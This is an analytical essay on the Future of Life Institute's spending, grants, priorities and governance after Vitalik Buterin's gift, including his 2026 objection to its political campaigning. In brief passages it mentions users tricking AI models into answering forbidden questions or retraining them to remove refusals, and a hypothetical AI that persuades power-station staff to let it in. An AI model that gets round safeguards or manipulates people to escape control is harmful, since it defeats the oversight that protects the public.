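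FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and six times as much as in 2023. This spending overtook its payroll of $5.0 million, even though FLI was also hiring. Legal and professional fees more than doubled, to $4.4 million. But FLI's grants grew even faster than its marketing and communications spending that year.

The line between the Future of Life Institute's grants and its campaign spending isn't sharp. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* funds online creators, but FLI runs it as one of its own projects and does not list it among its grant programmes. The payments may therefore be recorded under marketing or under contracts and awards, although a creator who gets $50,000 this way has received something very like a grant. FLI does call its payment to HITRECORD a grant.

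Lobbying in the legal sense is a small part of the total. Longterm Wiki lists $360,000, without a year. Adding FLI's European lobbying and its 2024 payment to Dentons, which that figure may already include, brings it to $836,000, about a seventh of what FLI spent on marketing in 2025. FLI is listed in the EU's Transparency Register and files its accounts with the German parliament's lobby register, but its programmes in Brussels and Berlin involve much more than what US tax law calls lobbying.

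These figures understate FLI's political work because the legal definition of lobbying is narrow. When a US charity runs an advertisement calling for AI regulation, it usually doesn't count as lobbying unless the advertisement takes a side on a particular bill. FLI's 2026 television campaign, which could cost up to $8 million, may therefore add little or nothing to its reported lobbying.

The accounts don't divide any of this spending by threat. FLI's most visible campaigns of 2025 were Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, both mainly about loss of control. Its most expensive known campaign, its 2026 advertising, was mainly about children, family life and work.

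Campaigning on autonomous weapons costs far less. In 2023 FLI "intensively advised and supported" Costa Rica's government on the regional conference that produced the Belén Communiqué. Similar conferences followed in Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago and the Philippines. FLI's programmes spent $480,042 on travel and events across all subjects in 2023, so these conferences must have cost FLI less than that.

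### Three orders of priority

In its position statement, FLI puts extreme risk, including loss of control, ahead of power concentration, and mentions autonomous weapons only in a list. Its campaign spending seems to have followed the same order until 2026, when worries about children and jobs became the most prominent themes in its advertising. In its grants, loss of control and power concentration are the top two, with no clear leader. Nuclear war comes third with at least $3 million, and autonomous weapons come last.

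Nuclear war is the only danger that ranks clearly higher in the institute's grants than in its recent campaigns. The institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade through films, pledges and diplomacy, but has made almost no grants for work on them.

The simplest explanation is that some dangers call for advocacy and others for research. A weapons treaty needs diplomacy, which costs little and does not appear as a grant, while studying famine after a nuclear war needs climate models and crop scientists. This explains well why grants for autonomous weapons and nuclear war differ, and the low cost of the Latin American campaign supports it.

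This explanation works less well for loss of control. FLI's main demand there, a prohibition, depends on diplomacy at least as much as a weapons treaty does, but FLI still paid for technical research.

FLI could also be leaving fields that other donors already cover, as its stated policy suggests. In technical AI safety, those donors are much larger. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million within five months on one call for technical safety research that closed in April 2025. That is nearly nine times the total of FLI's five technical grants in 2023. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.3 million for another round, which covered many causes.

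FLI's grant lists fit this explanation. In 2023, technical safety groups received 54% of the money from its 16 grants, but none of the eight grants highlighted for 2025 was specifically for technical research on controlling AI. However, someone who agrees with Aguirre that nobody can control superintelligence would have made the same change for a different reason, so the lists alone can't show which reason mattered more.

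But FLI has not consistently avoided crowded fields. It made several of its 2023 grants in the same rounds as Tallinn, one of the best-known donors to AI safety, and often to the same recipients. It also gave Talos $129,000, apparently after Open Philanthropy had recommended $662,378 (*Talos Network General Support*). Both choices would be hard to explain if FLI's main test were whether other donors had neglected a field.

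Power concentration fits the policy better. FLI opened its competition in 2024, before most large foundations funded much work on AI and democracy. They have since started funding it. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a group of funders that supports work on democratic institutions, workers' rights and journalism, three of the subjects FLI now funds. Under its policy, FLI should soon give less to these causes or fund parts of them that the others miss.

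Timing is another possible explanation, because grants can outlast the priorities behind them. Doctoral fellowships run for years, and in 2024 FLI was still paying for the nuclear research it had called for in 2022. One year's payments therefore reflect decisions made over several years.

However, FLI is less tied to old decisions than this suggests. It had no long-term grants payable at the end of 2025, and in at least one competition it renews support a year at a time, so it could have dropped many older projects. In public engagement, the grants came before the campaign, so a delay in grantmaking cannot explain their timing.

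### Biotechnology

FLI has made no known grant since 2021 specifically for work on the dangers of biotechnology. The closest is its grant for the Federation of American Scientists' project, which includes bioengineering. If that award were split equally among the project's topics, bioengineering's share would be $375,000, or 1.3% of the total awards in the table. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, received $769,000 in 2023 and could have spent some of it on biological threats, though FLI's description of the grant doesn't mention them.

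One grant that does mention biotechnology supports developing it, not preventing an engineered pandemic. In 2023 FLI gave the Foresight Institute $290,000, partly for a programme that maps promising technologies, and Foresight's interests include using biotechnology to reverse ageing and improve cognition. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) also lists an earlier award of $1 million for Existential Hope, which wasn't meant to prevent an engineered pandemic either.

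FLI has given more to biodiversity, a different subject. Besides its 2024 grant to Wise Ancestors, it gave $1.1 million to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance to launch the Wise Ancestors platform. Together, the two payments are more than three times the Federation's share for bioengineering. The table omits both because Aguirre sits on the Wise Ancestors board.

A lack of recipients is a poor excuse, since the SFF found a biosecurity group to support in 2024, Blueprint Biosecurity, though it gave only $78,000. FLI probably now sees biological danger mainly as something that AI makes worse, as its project on AI convergence suggests. If an AI system could guide an amateur through making a virus, limits on AI would also protect against pandemics, and FLI could reasonably spend its money on those limits. But they would do nothing about a trained virologist who needs no AI, or about a leak from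 a badly run laboratory. FLI's campaigns give these dangers as little attention as its grants do, so on biotechnology the grants do follow the campaigns, and the official list of focus areas is out of date.

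## Did the gift make it independent, and did it change its priorities?

Buterin's gift freed FLI from having to please donors, including Buterin. FLI's main priorities are older than the gift. Its methods changed more, as it went from a volunteer group that made small grants to a professional organisation that lobbies governments and buys advertising. The gift made that change possible, but progress in AI probably explains the timing. The drawback of FLI's independence is that hardly anyone outside its small circle of founders can make it change direction.

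### Independence from the donor

Buterin could have attached conditions to his gift, such as requiring FLI to spend it only on pandemic work. FLI would then have had to record the money as restricted. But he was in a hurry to give the coins away before their price collapsed.

Buterin kept a closer connection with the other half of the coins, which went to CryptoRelief. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026, CoinDesk) reports that CryptoRelief spent part of its money on medical infrastructure in India and part on Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative. FLI gave him no such role. He raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before he made them public in March 2026, and FLI kept campaigning, which is better evidence of its independence from him than anything on its website.

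FLI's rule is that donors do not influence its positions, but it used to describe Jaan Tallinn, who is both a donor and a director, as an "exception". By November 2026 it had changed this to say that Tallinn "has donated to FLI in the past" and that the conflict-of-interest rules bind him as they do the other four directors. The new wording makes his position sound more ordinary, but he has the same vote as before.

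### Independence from AI companies

FLI refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It now names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples of such companies, although Musk paid for FLI's first grants and was still on its board of advisers in March 2022, according to Wikipedia's entry on FLI at the time.

The rule applies to companies, not to people who own shares in them. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, now part of Google's parent company, and Fortune (2020) traced his fear of superhuman AI to that experience. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An investor in one AI company could gain from regulation that hurts its competitors, or from no regulation at all.

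FLI's behaviour gives little sign of either motive, and if any AI company has bought influence over FLI, it has gained little from it. In the month Anthropic sold shares to the public, Tegmark called it the "most guilty" company on self-improving AI. Google and Microsoft lost arguments to FLI during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report.

### Independence from other funders

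Before 2021 FLI had to satisfy several funders. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on FLI lists, without dates, $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tax returns in ProPublica's database show that FLI cut its spending by 63% in 2020, when contributions fell by 80%. At that time, a funder who disliked FLI's plans could seriously damage it by not giving again.

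Outside funders no longer have that power. If everyone except Lightcone had stopped giving in 2025, FLI would have lost only enough money to fund about seven hours of its work. Lightcone could stop funding FLI, but the two have shared most of their directors. FLI told the German parliament's lobby register that Lightcone's 2025 gift was unrestricted (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

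The gift therefore made FLI independent in all three respects. FLI presents this as an advantage, writing that the gift helps it pursue its mission "without compromise", but it also means that FLI does not have to listen to others.

### Buterin's objection

On 13 March 2026 Buterin explained on X how FLI got his money and why he disagreed with how FLI used it. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes the post at length. Buterin recalled that in 2021 FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" covering biology and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Since then, he wrote, an "internal pivot" had made "cultural and political action" FLI's primary method.

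His recollection of the plan matches what FLI published at the time. When FLI announced its $25 million grant programme in June 2021, it listed AI safety, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and nationalism inflamed by media bias. It promised money for "research, education or other beneficial activities" and for fellowships, possibly including summer programmes for high-school students. It did not mention lobbying or advertising.

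The programme was also the size of the largest gift Buterin had expected. He had probably seen a plan for spending about that much, and FLI then raised far more without any agreement on how to spend the rest.

Buterin's main fear is that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" will provoke a backlash and solve problems "in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". As an example, he cited biological safety, where he wrote that FLI mainly wants to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-making machines so that they won't produce anything dangerous. A DNA-making machine might, for instance, check each order against a list of known viruses and reject any match.

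He thinks such safeguards are fragile because users can trick AI models into answering forbidden questions, or retrain them until they stop refusing. He expects governments that rely on this method to respond to each failure with a stricter rule. They might start by banning open-source AI, because anyone can remove its safeguards. They might then back one "good-guy AI company" and stop everyone else from reaching its level, which would "make the rest of the world your enemy".

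He also expects governments to exempt their own security agencies from any restriction. He argued that those agencies are often a source of the danger, citing leaks from government laboratories as an example. A law that kept dangerous viruses from students but not from a military laboratory would not restrict some of the people most able to cause a pandemic.

Buterin prefers technology that protects people no matter who attacks them, an approach he calls d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. His priorities are air filtration, early pandemic detection, and secure computer hardware, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy While Defending His $500M* (2026). He had recently committed about $40 million to this approach, much of it for secure hardware. He wants the designs to be open so that no single company or government controls them.

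### FLI's reasons, and who is right

FLI did not immediately reply to CoinDesk's questions about the post. According to Buterin, FLI told him that the situation had changed since 2021, because artificial general intelligence was approaching fast and large AI companies had big lobbying budgets that somebody had to counter. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* also describes these reasons.

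In 2025, backers of the AI industry started Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, called its $100 million a "Hail Mary pass to block meaningful guardrails on AI", according to Newstalk ZB. FLI's 2026 advertising campaign could cost up to $8 million, less than a tenth as much.

The same committee also provides some evidence for Buterin's warning about a backlash. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, described AI's critics as a formidable opponent that had spent a decade building a network of think tanks and policy organisations. So each side can point to the other's money to justify raising more. Companies threatened with strict laws would probably have spent heavily on politics anyway, but a well-funded opponent makes it easier for them to ask for donations.

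Buterin and FLI agree that safeguards in open models are easy to remove. In response, FLI wants to limit who can build and release the most dangerous systems, while Buterin wants to make society harder to attack.

He has a good case on pandemics. Clean air in schools and offices would slow a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory or an animal. But equipping enough buildings would take years. A safeguard that stopped nine out of ten amateurs would be useful in the meantime, even if an expert could defeat it, and a government could pursue both.

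Defensive technology works less well against loss of control. Secure hardware could stop an AI system from breaking into a power station's computers, but not from persuading the staff to let it in. If Aguirre is right that superintelligence could eventually defeat any restraint, it could also defeat most of Buterin's defences. People who share FLI's fear therefore have reason to prefer preventing superintelligence, while Buterin's approach makes more sense to those who think it is distant.

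Buterin wants secure hardware that would protect a computer's owner from outsiders, including governments, while Aguirre wants secure hardware that would let governments stop the owner from running a forbidden model. Aguirre's use would require the kind of central power that Buterin distrusts.

FLI does not want Buterin's worst case. It opposes every company trying to build superintelligence, and it has been especially harsh on Anthropic, the company most likely to be cast as the good guy. But Buterin was warning about unintended results. A licensing law that FLI supported could leave one or two approved companies in business, particularly if their lobbyists helped write the details.

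His point about exemptions also applies to the EU's AI Act, which FLI helped to shape. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so FLI's success in Brussels did nothing about autonomous weapons, the danger for which governments are mainly responsible.

Buterin approves of some of FLI's political work. He praised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, released nine days before his post, for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians as well as America, Europe and China, and he welcomed FLI's research on power concentration. The declaration is itself cultural and political action, and it calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, which only powerful governments could enforce. He evidently minds FLI's campaigning less when it unites people around a principle than when it could lead to controls on particular technologies.

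Some accounts of the dispute also exaggerate how much FLI has spent. Malwa wrote that FLI is "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" in ways that make Buterin uncomfortable. FLI spent a total of $79.9 million from 2023 to 2025, including $43.2 million in grants. Its own programmes, which include all of its lobbying and advertising, cost $32.3 million. That is about 8% of the roughly $400 million left from the gift after investment losses.

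### Before and after 2021

From 2014 to 2020 FLI's yearly revenue was between $0.2 million and $3.3 million. Its tax returns for those years show no salaries at all, although it may have paid contractors. But its campaigns covered many of the same threats as today:

| Subject | Before the gift | Since the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Research grants in 2015 and 2018 | Fellowships, the pause letter, a proposed prohibition |
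| Autonomous weapons | Open letter, film, researchers' pledge | Second film, work on a treaty |
| Nuclear war | Awards to two Soviet officers | Research programme, *Artificial Escalation* |
| Biological threats | Awards for work on bioweapons and smallpox | Almost no grants |
| Power concentration | Some research on the economics of automation | 13 awards, lobbying on the AI Act |
| Children, family and religion | No known campaign | Advertising, the declaration, grants |

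The awards in the table are Future of Life Awards, which FLI gives to people whose good deeds it thinks the world has overlooked. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry lists the winners. The first winner, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Stanislav Petrov, another winner, correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Matthew Meselson won in 2019 for helping to bring about the ban on biological weapons, and Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege won in 2020 for helping to eradicate smallpox.

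Biology is the priority that most clearly lost out. FLI honoured work in the field two years in a row and named engineered pandemics in its 2021 plan, then gave almost nothing to prevent them. Buterin is right that FLI departed from the plan on biology. But it kept to much of the rest, paying for AI safety fellowships, research on nuclear war, hopeful visions of the future and a news organisation meant to counter media bias.

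He is only partly right that campaigning is new. By 2018, FLI had already taken political action by producing an open letter to governments, a film timed to coincide with a UN meeting, and a public pledge. But it used to rely on volunteers and famous supporters. Now it has a policy staff of 20, a law firm, and enough money to advertise on television.

### Did the money or the technology drive the change?

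FLI attributes its change in priorities to AI advancing faster than it had expected. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and FLI's pause letter is dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Other people who received no such gift also changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

The spending figures support this explanation. FLI's spending on marketing and communications did not rise sharply until 2025, four years after the gift. By then AI models were much more capable, and the industry was funding its own political campaign. If money alone had driven the change, FLI would probably have started advertising heavily in 2021 or 2022, when it was richest.

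But FLI began to build its political staff before ChatGPT. The best-paid person on its 2021 tax return was Jared Brown, director of US and international policy, who earned $124,136, twice as much as Aguirre. By 2022 FLI was also paying Mark Brakel as director of policy and Blake Pierson as director of communications, outreach and operations. In March 2022 Wikipedia already described FLI as focusing primarily on artificial general intelligence and lobbying in the United States, the EU and the UN. Rapid AI progress after 2022 therefore cannot have caused the early hiring, the lobbying or the focus on artificial general intelligence.

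The gift and the technology probably affected different things. An open letter is cheap, so FLI could have called for a pause in 2023 without Buterin's money, and very likely would have, but it could not have paid for the advertising. The $1.2 million it spent on ads in North Carolina was two and a half times its 2020 revenue, and an $8 million campaign would have cost more than twice what it raised in its best year before the gift.

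Without the gift, FLI would probably have changed its views in the same way but remained a small group with well-known supporters. It would also have found it harder to add causes such as child safety, because it might have been able to afford only one campaign.

### What critics say about the money

In March 2024 Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, which InfluenceWatch cites in its profile of FLI. The figure in the headline was the coins' book value. By then FLI had passed on nearly all the money and was a fairly small charity, with net assets of $1.2 million at the end of 2023. The influence that the money gave its founders had also moved to other organisations.

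Critics have also asked how such wealth affects governments. Politico found that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the AI Act. Some people worried that FLI was drawing attention to unlikely threats and away from more pressing ones. Most agreed, though, that it had been effective, and one described its staff as "rather pragmatic".

This worry applies even if everything FLI says is true. A civil servant with three months to draft a section of a law will naturally use the help on offer. If one group supplies legal advice and model clauses about advanced AI, while a group concerned with biased welfare software can't afford a lawyer, the section on advanced AI will probably be better. The law then reflects who could pay for experts as well as which danger is greater.

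Since its pause letter, FLI has answered that concern about future harms does not exclude concern about present ones. This is largely true of the AI Act, since required testing of a general-purpose model can uncover racial bias as well as an ability to design weapons. It is less true of FLI's campaign against superintelligence, which would not help someone wrongly denied a benefit because of a crude program.

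David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a cruder attack in 2025 when he complained of "propaganda money" behind the fear of AI. Fortune (2025) traced most of the money he meant to effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its members often give priority to preventing human extinction. FLI does have links to the movement, and its 2021 announcement called Buterin a "philanthropic supporter of effective altruism". But Sacks is a venture capitalist whose friends in the industry have much more money to spend on propaganda, and neither side's funding shows whether superintelligence is dangerous.

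### Who can hold FLI to account?

FLI has no members who can vote out its leaders, as a trade union does. It also barely needs donors, so it doesn't have to persuade them every year, as a charity that depends on donations does. Its five founders choose the directors and fill those positions themselves.

The board's main formal restraint is the Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), which it adopted almost three years after the gift and well after the large transfers of 2022. Directors must tell the board if their personal interests or duties to another organisation might affect a decision. A director who does so can give information but must then leave the meeting while the others decide whether a conflict exists. If they find one, they can approve the transaction only after considering whether it is fair and in FLI's interest, and whether FLI could reasonably get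 better terms elsewhere.

These rules are sensible for ordinary cases, such as hiring a director's cousin, but they work badly when most of the board has the same conflict. If Lightcone's board hasn't changed since 2022, four of FLI's five directors would have to leave before a vote on a grant to Lightcone, and Krakovna would have to decide alone.

The policy also has exceptions that suit FLI's circumstances. Under it, a director does not have a conflict merely by holding a position at another nonprofit that seeks money from the same source, or at a partner in a joint project. Both exceptions are reasonable, since experts often serve on several boards. But FLI shares its main source of money, many of its projects and most of its directors with related organisations, so the exceptions cover much of what an outsider would want checked.

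The rules on pay are stricter. Anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI cannot take part in deciding directors' pay, and those who do decide must compare the proposed amount with pay at similar organisations. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and paid $333,185 in consulting fees to a director. It did not name the recipient of either payment. Tallinn and Krakovna, who took no pay up to 2024, are the obvious people to approve such sums.

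The policy's procedures cover transactions and pay, and nothing in it requires a director to step aside from a decision about strategy. A director with shares in an AI company might have to declare them as a possible influence on their judgment, but the policy has no specific test for whether that director should vote on a campaign against the company or one of its competitors.

The IRS and the attorney general of Pennsylvania, where FLI is incorporated, can act if insiders enrich themselves. An auditor checks that the accounts are accurate. None of them can object that FLI should have spent less on advertising and more on pandemics, because an unconditional gift leaves that choice to the board.

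Lobbying laws require FLI to disclose more, but how much more depends on the country. FLI told the EU's Transparency Register that it spent €446,619 on advocacy there in 2024, including salaries and outside advisers, according to Longterm Wiki. In its US tax return for the same year, it classed only $36,665 of its European spending as lobbying. Its US lobbying filings totaled about $450,000 by March 2026, according to Congress.wiki. A German government register shows that Lightcone funds FLI, while FLI's own finances page mentions only "funds functioning as an endowment".

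FLI's allies probably have the most practical influence over it. Its 2026 campaign depended on unions, churches and parents' groups for reach it could not buy, and they can leave if they think FLI is using them. But allies who receive grants from FLI have a reason to stay quiet. Journalists can embarrass FLI and Congress can ignore it, but a legislator can reject a proposal without knowing who paid for it.

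FLI could make itself more accountable without giving up its independence. It could add directors who have no part in Lightcone, publish the name and amount of every grant, including those from donor-advised funds, and pay outsiders to review whether its campaigns work. FLI already has outside experts grade AI companies on their safety practices, so it would be inconsistent to object to outside review of its own work.

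At FLI's 2025 rate of spending, the money known to be at Lightcone will run out in about 2028. Unless the founders have other reserves to use, FLI will then have to raise money from donors who can refuse.
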